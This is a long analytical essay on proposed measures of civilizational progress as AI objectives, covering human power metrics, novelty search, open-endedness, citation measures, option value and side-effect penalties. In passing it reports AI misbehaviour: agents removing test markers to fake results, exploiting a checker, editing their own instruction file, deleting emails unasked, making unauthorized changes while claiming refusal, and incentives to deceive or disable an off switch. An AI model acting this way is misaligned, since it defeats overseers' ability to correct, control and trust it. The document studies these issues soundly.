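Heitzig and Potham list several incentives that may be less desirable. The robot might deceive people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them cooperate. It might refuse to be paused or destroyed. It might widen the gap in power between people and AI systems, for instance by doing research that only it could understand. It might also shift power from some people to others, or from one period to another.

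Their general reply is that the robot would do these things only when they increased measured aggregate human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This is reasonable for some of the list, since any policy that reduces inequality shifts power between people, but it is a weak defence of deception and of resisting shutdown. If the metric is wrong in the ways described above, a rise in measured power isn't evidence that the deception helped people, and people would need to be able to stop the robot to correct the metric.

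Some of Heitzig and Potham's remedies are more convincing. Penalizing the robot when people's beliefs about one another differ from its model's predictions would discourage it from misleading them. To keep people from becoming dependent on the robot, developers could make it plan as though it might break down at any step, or even turn against human power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent experts to look for ways the whole approach could fail. They present the approach as possibly safer than maximizing an external reward, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that any of their measures is a safe objective by itself.

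### Power as a limit or a check

Developers could instead use human power as a constraint on an AI system that pursues some other objective. This resembles impact measures such as attainable utility preservation, except that it protects what people can do rather than what the AI system can do. In one version that Heitzig and Potham describe, the robot helps its user but may take only actions that keep people's expected long-term power at or above what it would be if today's level lasted forever. A robot under this constraint wouldn't invent ringtones for their own sake, because it would gain nothing from giving people extra power. But it could still use ringtones to make up for a career it had taken away, and if the constraint also covered newborns, the robot would have to compensate for every birth.

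The measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose for systems already in use needs much less modelling. It compares how often people attain a goal they pursue with how often they would attain it by chance, and an auditor can get both figures from records of people's interactions with the system. If users of an AI booking service got the appointment they wanted 80 per cent of the time last year and 60 per cent this year, while chance would have given them 20 per cent in both years, they have lost some of their power over the service. The auditor could notice this loss without a model of the whole world or a list of everything people might want. But the records cover only people who use the system, so the auditor would also have to look for anyone in the bystander's position.

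## Open-endedness and the steady production of novelty

The measures discussed so far require someone to decide in advance what counts as better, whether that is income, satisfaction or the power to attain goals. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley think this is a mistake when the goal is ambitious. In their view, progress has no fixed target, and people make great discoveries by pursuing what is new and interesting. A society could then judge its progress by how steadily it produces new things.

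### Why ambitious goals can mislead a search

People searching for a distant goal usually judge progress by how closely a result resembles the goal, but the early steps towards an invention seldom resemble it. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and the telephone. A government that wanted a fast calculating machine in 1900, and paid for whatever came closest to one, would have funded better mechanical calculators. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley conclude that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its gradient will be, meaning that small improvements in the measure become a worse guide to the goal.

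Stanley's research group saw this happen on a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. One line of pictures ended in a convincing skull. When the researchers gave a computer the skull as a target and rewarded it for likeness, the results were still terrible after 30,000 generations. The earlier pictures in the line that led to the skull did not look like skulls, and visitors had kept them for other reasons.

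Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, and some goals have been reached by pursuing them directly, as when NASA put people on the Moon. The argument is most convincing for goals whose intermediate steps nobody knows yet, which probably include the best state a civilization could reach.

### Robots in a maze

Lehman and Stanley tested their idea by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method lets the networks whose robots finish closest to the exit have the most offspring. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards robots for finishing somewhere new. The novelty of a robot *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones:

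*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, *μ*ᵢ).

Here *μ*ᵢ is the *i*th most similar robot, and the distance depends only on where the two robots finished. Lehman and Stanley also tried choosing parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

| Maze | Runs of each method | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
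| Hard | 40 | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 100 | 2 | 5 | not tried |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit, so the networks that scored well on closeness steered robots into them and kept them there. Rewarding closeness worked no better than selecting networks at random.

Other studies have found the same effect in some mazes but not all. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports 50 runs of each method on three mazes. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in every run on the easiest maze and in none on the other two, while novelty search succeeded in 14 runs on the hardest. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compares the methods on a large set of computer-generated mazes instead of a few designed to be deceptive. Novelty search succeeded more often than rewarding closeness in 40 per cent of these mazes, and needed about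 10 per cent fewer attempts per success.

The last row of the table, where two of the maze's walls were removed, matters most for a civilization. Robots could wander into the empty space outside, where every spot was new but the networks learned nothing about the maze. *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (Cuccu and Gomez, 2011) likewise found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage in a task with a much larger range of possible solutions. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds that novelty search can do badly when the description of behaviour includes things unrelated to the task. A society can produce novelty in countless ways unrelated to anyone's welfare, so it resembles the open maze much more than the closed one.

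One remedy is to combine novelty with a conventional score. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) describes another, which is to give no credit for novelty to anything that fails a minimum standard of performance. Both bring back a judgement about what is good. Kistemaker and Whiteson also point out that somebody has to choose which features of behaviour count, which requires knowing which features affect success, though not how they affect it. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley counted only where the robot finished, because only that mattered for reaching the exit.

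### New to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define novelty by how badly an observer predicts it. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, theories or games. At time *t* the observer has seen the first *t* artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, number *T*. The loss *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

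- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*′)] > E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: for every *T* and every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[*ℓ*(*t*′, *T*)] < E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, something further ahead would always be even harder to predict. Learnability means that the more of the sequence the observer has seen, the better they can predict what comes later. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a physics student. To someone who knows only Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to predict and quantum mechanics is harder still, but studying the earlier theories makes the later ones easier to predict.

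Random noise fails this test. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin forever. Once the observer knows the coin is fair, every toss carries one bit of surprise. That amount never changes, so there is no novelty. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that shows noise and keeps switching to a new, randomly chosen kind. Each switch is a surprise, but the earlier kinds of noise don't help the observer predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable.

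Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and boring to an alien who already knows everything about flight. DeepMind's AdA, an AI agent trained on billions of variations of simulated tasks, kept acquiring surprising new skills for about a month before the novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

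### Noise that passes the test

The definition excludes plain noise but not noise that accumulates. Suppose a publisher tosses a coin once a year and issues a book listing every result so far. Someone who has read the first 10 books can't predict 2 of the tosses in book 12, or 90 of those in book 100, so later books are always less predictable. Someone who has read the first 50 has only 50 unknown tosses in book 100, so reading more always helps with prediction. This worthless series meets both conditions exactly, for any reader who remembers the books.

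Hughes and colleagues would answer that the reader has chosen the wrong loss. They define the interesting parts of an artifact as the features the observer decides are useful to learn about, and nobody needs to know the tosses. This is a fair reply, but it means that only the choice of loss separates valuable novelty from junk. That choice is as hard as choosing the weights in the Human Development Index, and less visible.

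The conditions also don't require any particular speed, so a system would still be open-ended if the unpredictability of its new artifacts kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. The conditions give only a yes or no, and an optimizer needs a score. A developer would have to add one, perhaps the total reduction in the observer's errors over a year.

### Older measures of evolution

Researchers who simulate evolution on computers wanted to measure open-endedness long before this definition. In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues proposed statistics that treat an evolving system as a changing set of components, such as species or genes. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a species' activity as its population, minus the part that would have occurred without natural selection, summed over the species' lifetime. The researchers track the average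 activity of all species, the amount of new activity, and the number of species.

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) describes a test under which a system has unbounded evolution if new activity is always positive and either the number of components or their average activity grows without limit. The fossil record since the first large animals passes this test, but two well-known simulations, Echo and Tierra, do not. The test doesn't distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from mere recombinations, which is a serious omission when applying it to a culture.

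The test for unbounded activity is also easy to pass. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models to reach unbounded activity and succeeded, but found the result so underwhelming as to conclude that there had to be more to open-ended evolution. A soap factory could pass the test by adding a new colour every year and never withdrawing an old one. After 100 years it would sell 100 colours with an average age of about 50 years, and both numbers would keep growing for as long as the factory existed.

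Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, tried to make the measures harder to satisfy. They count only organisms whose descendants are still alive a set number of generations later, which excludes random mutants that soon die out. They then separately measure how much the population changes, how much of it has never appeared before, how diverse it is, and how complex its organisms are. In their digital organisms, complexity depends on how many instructions an organism can't lose without harm.

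In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) criticize both approaches because activity statistics require an arbitrary initial choice of components and some of the MODES measures make sense only in one simulation platform. They propose a score that is zero both for a system that settles into one repeating pattern and for pure noise. The score rises when a system keeps moving between long patterns and stays in each for a while. They present it as a diagnostic for one aspect of open-endedness and warn against using it alone.

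Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) show how much such scores depend on irrelevant factors. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, they reran 40 simulated worlds of flowing matter at six sizes and for seven lengths of time. Total evolutionary activity grew with world size and run length, but activity per unit of matter and time generally fell. They also measured complexity by the size of a compressed video of each world, and chaotic stages made the largest files. The worlds they found most interesting balanced several measures rather than scoring highest on any one.

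### What a maximizer of novelty would do

An AI system rewarded for activity statistics would behave like the soap factory. If the components were products, it would split every product into thousands of versions and keep them all on sale. Scoring well on MODES would be harder because a trivial version isn't complex, but the system could add useless complexity. For example, it could design a building permit that requires 500 signatures and becomes invalid if one is missing. Every signature would then be essential, and the permit would be more complex than any before it. The system could maximize López-Díaz and colleagues' score by repeating one long cycle of fashions for a century and then switching to another.

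A system rewarded for teaching its observer new things could exploit that reward in a different way. It would get more reward from observers who know little, so it could choose to teach children instead of experts, or keep a discovery secret and release it in a thousand instalments. It could also invent an imaginary country with its own grammar, history and law, and add a volume every week. Readers would find each volume surprising and would understand it better for having read the others. Some would enjoy the series very much, but it wouldn't help solve practical problems such as curing disease.

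The definition of open-endedness does not separate dangerous novelties from good ones, so a new pathogen that a virologist finds as surprising and instructive as a new vaccine would score just as high. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that an undirected system may create things people can use for harm. They treat safety as a minimum requirement and say that nobody yet knows how to steer an open-ended system towards a goal effectively without making it less open-ended.

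The learnability condition offers some protection because it would discourage some kinds of incomprehensible technology. If an AI system's inventions become too complex for people to follow, the system stops being open-ended for human observers, so a score based on human observers would penalize it. But technology that people understand can still be dangerous, as nuclear weapons are.

### Tests that go out of date

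Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should solve these safety problems before deploying open-ended AI. Their central point is that tests of an open-ended system examine a poor sample of its future output, because the system by definition goes on to produce things that are harder to predict. Testers of an ordinary product can hope that next year's units will resemble the ones they examined. Let *R* be the harm observers expect from an artifact, given what they know now, and let *ε* be the most harm they will accept. A safety certificate fails if an artifact with *R* ≤ *ε* passes the test and a later one has *R* > *ε*.

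Sheth and colleagues' argument shows that an auditor can't certify an open-ended system once and leave it alone. It doesn't show that the system's later artifacts will be harmful, and they concede that a failure of alignment with human values doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. A system that composed stranger and stranger symphonies, for example, would meet the novelty condition without hurting anyone.

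They also describe early signs of trouble in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. In one reported case, the agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to the file that governs its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. In another, when its working memory filled up, the agent lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's emails. Both accounts are second-hand. Neither agent had novelty as its goal, so the cases are better evidence about software that changes itself than about open-endedness.

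### Asking a language model what is interesting

If formulas can't separate interesting novelty from junk, a language model might, because it is trained on so much of what people have found worth writing about. Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune proposed this in 2023 with OMNI, a system that chooses tasks for an AI agent to practise. Earlier methods picked the tasks at which the agent was improving fastest, but an agent can improve forever at trivial variations, such as collecting two logs, then three. OMNI also uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. Agents trained this way learned more than agents whose tasks were chosen for improvement alone. In a 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, language models also write the code for new tasks, and a judge rejects any that aren't interestingly different from earlier ones.

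Hughes and colleagues call such a judge a proxy observer, because it is part of the system and substitutes for the people outside it. Optimizing hard against this proxy could therefore fail, as it does with the reward models used to train chatbots. For example, a system might learn which words make the judge rate a task as interesting.

Using a language model as the judge is also in tension with Lehman and Stanley's original argument that nobody can recognize the important steps in advance, because they don't resemble what they lead to. The model learns from what people found interesting in the past. A judge trained on books from 1900 might have ranked a glowing glass tube well below an ingenious new gearbox. It would still have been far better than a rule that couldn't distinguish either one from a new colour of soap, so the problem is a reason to use several different judges and leave some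 room for chance.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Newer systems apply the idea of an archive to AI agents that rewrite their own code. The best-known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It starts with one coding agent. At each step it picks an agent from its archive, has that agent modify its own code, tests the modified agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Agents with mediocre scores stay in the archive, in case they lead to something better. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. A version that built only on the latest agent did worse, which supports Lehman and Stanley's view.

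In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming that they had run software tests when they hadn't. They detected these false claims using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed not to. The AI company Sakana had a similar problem in February 2025, when it announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves code for graphics chips, had made some programs 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users found that one program reported to be very fast was slower than the original, and Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the code that checked the results.

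Both systems had a performance score to raise, so these cases can't be blamed on the pursuit of novelty. But a search that tries many unusual variations has more chances to find a loophole, and an archive can preserve it for later agents to build on. The archive also helps auditors. Because the Darwin Gödel Machine records which agent came from which, the researchers could trace the change that removed the markers.

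### Counting papers and patents

The usual measures of novelty for a whole society are counts of scientific papers and patents. These counts are easy to collect, and they rise when research expands. But governments and universities have rewarded both for decades, and the rewards have distorted the counts. Chinese local governments subsidized patent applications so generously that many people filed worthless ones, and in January 2021 the national patent office ordered an end to these subsidies by June.

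The effect of rewarding the number of papers is less clear. Linda Butler (2003) found that when Australia began funding universities partly by how many papers they published, output rose most in journals with little influence. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues (2017) re-examined the case and concluded that the influence of Australian research had improved. Even if they are right, counting papers gives researchers a reason to split one good paper into several.

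Economists have a measure that compares results with effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues define research productivity by

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

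How bad the decline in research productivity looks depends on the unit. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, so going from 2,300 transistors, as on Intel's first processor in 1971, to 4,600 counts the same as going from 10 billion to 20 billion. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has soared. Percentage growth doesn't count ideas, though it is a sensible measure for economists, who are interested in living standards.

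Research productivity would be a perverse objective, because an AI system told to maximize growth per researcher would keep only the most productive researcher. Suppose 100 researchers produce growth of 2 per cent a year, and the best 10 alone would produce 1 per cent. Dismissing the other 90 would halve growth but multiply research productivity by five.

### Disruptiveness

Another approach tries to measure whether a paper changes the direction of its field. Suppose that, among later papers, *a* cite a paper but none of its sources, *b* cite both the paper and its sources, and *c* cite only the sources. Its disruptiveness is

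(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

The idea is that after a real breakthrough, people stop citing the work that came before it. A paper with *a* = 6, *b* = 2 and *c* = 2 scores 0.4. The maximum is 1, and a paper that everyone cites along with its sources scores −1.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) applied this score to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they examined. Many journalists took this as evidence that scientific progress was slowing.

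Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) objected that much of the decline came from papers with no recorded references. With no references for later papers to cite, *b* and *c* are zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such papers are more common in the early records, often because the database is incomplete. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after excluding these papers. Other critics point out that reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which by itself lowers the score.

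This dispute is about the past, when hardly anyone was trying to raise the score. An optimizer could deliberately exploit the flaw by publishing papers without references. Readers would then find it harder to check where the ideas came from, so the research would get worse along with the statistic, as Campbell's law predicts.

### When papers become cheap to write

Until recently, writing a paper took enough work to limit how many worthless ones people could produce. AI has removed much of that limit. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October the site limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the cap a stopgap and reported that moderators were seeing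 more "thin papers of narrow scope". The cap doesn't limit how many people submit, and October's total was even higher, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The number of papers rose because researchers whose careers depend on publishing had a new tool, even though nobody had told an AI system to maximize that number. Some of the additional papers probably report real discoveries that would otherwise have taken years, but we can't tell how many from the count.

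The moderators could tell that papers had less substance because they looked at the papers themselves. An auditor checking whether an AI system adds to human knowledge could do the same with a random sample of papers. Specialists who didn't know which papers came from the AI would say whether each had taught them something they could use. The auditor would ask again five years later, when the useful results should have led to others. This would cost far more than counting papers, and it would work only while nobody rewarded the system based on the specialists' answers.

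## Option value and reversibility

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps mediocre agents in its archive because one of them may turn out to be useful. Economists make a similar case for keeping forests and hospitals, based on their option value. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice available, especially when people will know more later. It is an appealing basis for measuring progress because nobody knows what the best possible society looks like, but most people would agree that a society is doing badly if it destroys its chances of finding out.

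### Why a forest can be worth keeping for now

Weisbrod (1964) introduced the idea of option value to economics in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*. A family may be willing to pay to keep a national park open in case they want to visit one day. A private owner can charge for visits but not for the possibility of visiting, and so may close a park that is worth more to the public than it costs to run. If the land becomes a quarry, nobody can reopen the park when demand returns. Weisbrod concluded that a subsidy may be justified in such cases.

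This kind of option value depends on how people feel about risk, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that it can be negative. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by Claude Henry gave a reason for caution that applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk. It requires only that a choice is irreversible and that waiting will bring information. Economists usually call the benefit of waiting in such cases quasi-option value.

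Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now, which yields 20 in total. If it waits, the forest yields 3 now. Later, the forest is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30 if left standing, perhaps 30 because it contains a plant that cures a disease. The government could also clear it then, which would yield 10.

If the government will never find out what the forest is worth, its best choice after waiting is to keep the forest, for an expected value of 15. Waiting is then worth 3 + 15 = 18, so the government should clear the forest now. If it will find out in time, it can keep the forest when the forest is worth 30 and clear it for 10 when it is worth 0, for an average of 20. Waiting is then worth 3 + 20 = 23, which is 5 more than without the chance to learn, so the government should wait.

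In general, if *V* is the unknown later value of the forest and *D* is the value of clearing it later, the chance to learn is worth

E[max(*V*, *D*)] − max(E[*V*], *D*),

where E is the average over what the government might discover. This can't be negative, because a government that learns something can always ignore it. It is zero if no possible discovery would change the decision. If the forest were going to be worth either 16 or 14, the government would keep it in both cases, and finding out which would gain it nothing.

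Economists don't all use the same definition. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use the one above. The OECD prefers to compare waiting with the best choice the government could commit to today, which gives 23 − 20 = 3. The 5 is what learning adds to the value of waiting, and the 3 is how much better off the government is overall by waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a wild relative of corn that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. It regrows every year and resists several viruses that attack ordinary corn. Using partly hypothetical figures, they estimated the expected future benefit of preserving its habitat at $0.76 billion and of developing the land at $3.11 billion. The chance to learn was still worth $0.33 billion, so developing at once made sense only if it brought in at least $0.33 billion more than preservation in the first period.

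The argument for waiting has limits. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land, but often people learn only by trying. A school system that keeps an AI tutor out of every classroom can't find out whether the tutor helps children, so it would learn more from a small trial than from waiting.

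Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but allows warming it can't undo. Quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn more before committing, may also be modest. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. In a small survey about a polluted lake in Iowa, however, the value lost by giving up the chance to learn more came to over 75 per cent of what people would pay to improve the water.

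### Penalizing a robot for what it makes impossible

AI researchers have used option value to limit the damage from incomplete objectives. A robot whose only objective is to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way. Developers can't list everything the robot shouldn't break, but they can reduce its reward whenever it makes other outcomes impossible.

The simplest penalty for irreversibility applies when the robot can't return to its starting state. It works badly because it is the same size for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the task is to make an omelette, the robot has to break eggs, which already triggers the full penalty, so setting fire to the kitchen adds no further penalty.

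Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the damage. *R*(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the robot can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if the robot is already there, smaller the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is

*d* = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

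where *s* is the current state, *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, and the sum covers all |*S*| possible states *y*. Suppose a room has ten possible states, the vase is intact in five of them, and the robot could reach all ten before it broke the vase. If we ignore delays, the penalty for breaking it is 5/10. New possibilities elsewhere don't reduce the penalty, because the formula counts only losses.

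Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the robot a set of extra goals, which can be random, and define its reward for taking action *a* in state *s* as

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

*R* is the reward for the task, *Q*ᵢ is how well the robot could do at extra goal *i* afterwards, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the robot could score 10 on one goal and 6 on another after doing nothing, but 7 and 8 after some action. The changes add up to 3 + 2 = 5. Dividing by 16, the total score after doing nothing, gives 0.31. With *λ* at 0.67, the robot's reward falls by about 0.21.

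AUP penalizes gains as well as losses to discourage a robot from disabling its off switch. A robot that someone is about to shut down can improve its prospects at nearly every goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with a penalty on losses alone disabled the switch when the baseline was a world in which the robot had done nothing.

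Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the robot for leaving the world in a state where it could carry out a later, unknown task. The bonus when the current task ends is

*β* × Σ *F*(*i*) × E[*γ*^max(*N*ᵢ(*s*), *N*ᵢ(*s*′))].

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is to reach state *i*, and *β* sets the importance of future tasks. The discount *γ* is slightly less than 1. *N*ᵢ(*s*) is the number of steps the task would take from where the robot left things, and *N*ᵢ(*s*′) is the number it would take if the robot had done nothing. Because the formula uses the larger of these two numbers, the robot gains nothing by making tasks easier than they would have been anyway.

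### The choice of baseline

All three methods compare the world with some alternative, and each choice of alternative can cause its own kind of bad behaviour:

| The robot compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| How things were at the start | It takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| How things would be if it had never acted | It earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back to break |
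| How things would be if it had skipped its latest action | It leaves a door open, and the wind breaks a vase |

In the last case, the robot has already incurred the penalty for opening the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. "Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. If a robot driving on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, and spilling coffee over the seats does not count as a side effect when compared with a crash.

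### From gridworlds to offices

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. In the AUP experiments, an ordinary agent behaved badly in three of five rooms, for example by pushing a crate into a corner. An agent with the relative reachability penalty failed in two, and an AUP agent that could plan ahead passed all five. Turner and colleagues attributed most of AUP's advantage to its baseline and its penalty for gains, which relative reachability could adopt. The AUP agent also needed a well-chosen *λ*, and it never finished its task when *λ* was above 1.

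The future-task method avoided every side effect in the rooms where its bonus could be calculated exactly. In a puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent using an approximate bonus caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, based on a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, and described side effects as a large and unsolved problem. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP on this test with a single extra goal, which a program had derived from random exploration. Across four tasks, the AUP agent caused between 28 and about 75 per cent of the side effects of an ordinary agent. It earned at least as much reward as the ordinary agent in three tasks and less in the fourth. When the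 researchers raised the penalty far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

These results come from an earlier period of AI. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that such measures have worked only in fairly simple settings, because they require an agent to observe the state of its world, and nobody can list all the states of an office, let alone a country. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models.

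Most recent work on language-model agents measures simpler things, such as whether the user authorized a change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorized, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. When the request was ambiguous, the figure was 38.8 per cent, although the agents had been instructed to ask. The rate varied almost fivefold between models that were about equally good at completing the tasks, so a user can infer little about side effects from task success. The test doesn't measure how much harm the unauthorized changes would do. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents take an irreversible action and afterwards claim to have refused.

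Undoing a change is also harder than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes of reversibility. They consider an action fully reversible only if the agent has a complete record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Leaking a document fails the last condition, however many backups exist. In one of their tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then added to it. Restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work. This is the sushi problem again, because returning to the starting point also reverses what other people have done since.

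Waghmare and Sufi's ratings also involved a lot of judgement. One of them reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI and agreed exactly with the draft class for only 75. The disagreements were partly about who could restore the original state and whether outsiders might have seen the change. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adds that a better language model can't lessen the consequences of an irreversible action, and that the remedy is to change the tools. For example, a bank could hold every payment an agent makes for an hour before sending it.

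### Whose options count

An agent's options are also a form of power. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. Turner proves that in a wide range of simplified worlds, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown.

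Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. It cares only about which state it ends in. The shutdown state comes first in a quarter of the possible rankings of the four states, so the agent should keep running for three-quarters of possible goals. If there were 99 other final states, it should keep running for 99 per cent of possible goals.

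These theorems are about perfectly optimal agents, and "most goals" gives equal weight to goals that no developer would choose. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so we can't use the theorems to estimate how likely a real AI system is to resist shutdown. But if developers reward a system directly for having options, they make power its goal, and we can predict trouble without a theorem. The future-task bonus without a baseline is almost exactly this kind of reward. In the sushi test, the agent with that bonus took the diner's food every time, because some possible later tasks involved the dish.

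AUP discourages an agent from gaining power, as intended, but it doesn't ensure that people keep theirs. Suppose a robot with a master key locks a tenant out of a flat. Because the robot can unlock the door at any time, it can still bring about every state it could before, including the one with the tenant inside. Relative reachability would therefore count almost no loss, even though the tenant has nowhere to sleep. This problem gets worse as systems become more capable. A system that could rebuild a demolished church would count the demolition as reversible, even if the congregation could never rebuild it.

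*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes both AUP and the future-task method because the futures they protect are "the agent's own options". Heitzig and Potham make the same criticism of AUP and relative reachability, and their human power metric instead counts what people can attain. A measure of civilizational progress needs this correction, because if it counted the options of "the world" without specifying who could exercise them, it might rise as an AI system took control of everything.

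### Keeping humanity's options open

Economists usually apply option value to facts that people may discover, such as what a plant can cure. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies it to uncertainty about future preferences. Some philosophers extend it to moral uncertainty. Toby Ord has proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then spend a long time working out what future would be best before doing anything it can't take back. Ord and fellow philosopher William MacAskill call this the long reflection.

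*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays for the research organization Forethought, explains why the choice of future might matter so much. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, its future will be a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the value of the best future. Making a surviving civilization's future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. MacAskill's own estimates are close to these, but he is much less sure that anyone can improve the long-term future than that there is room to improve it.

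MacAskill also thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best outcome, rather than for a utopia. In viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. The long reflection is one form viatopia might take. His ideas for keeping options open include preventing an autocracy after the arrival of human-level AI, slowing the process by which AI systems improve AI, and making important commitments explicitly temporary. For instance, a treaty dividing up the solar system's resources could expire after 30 years.

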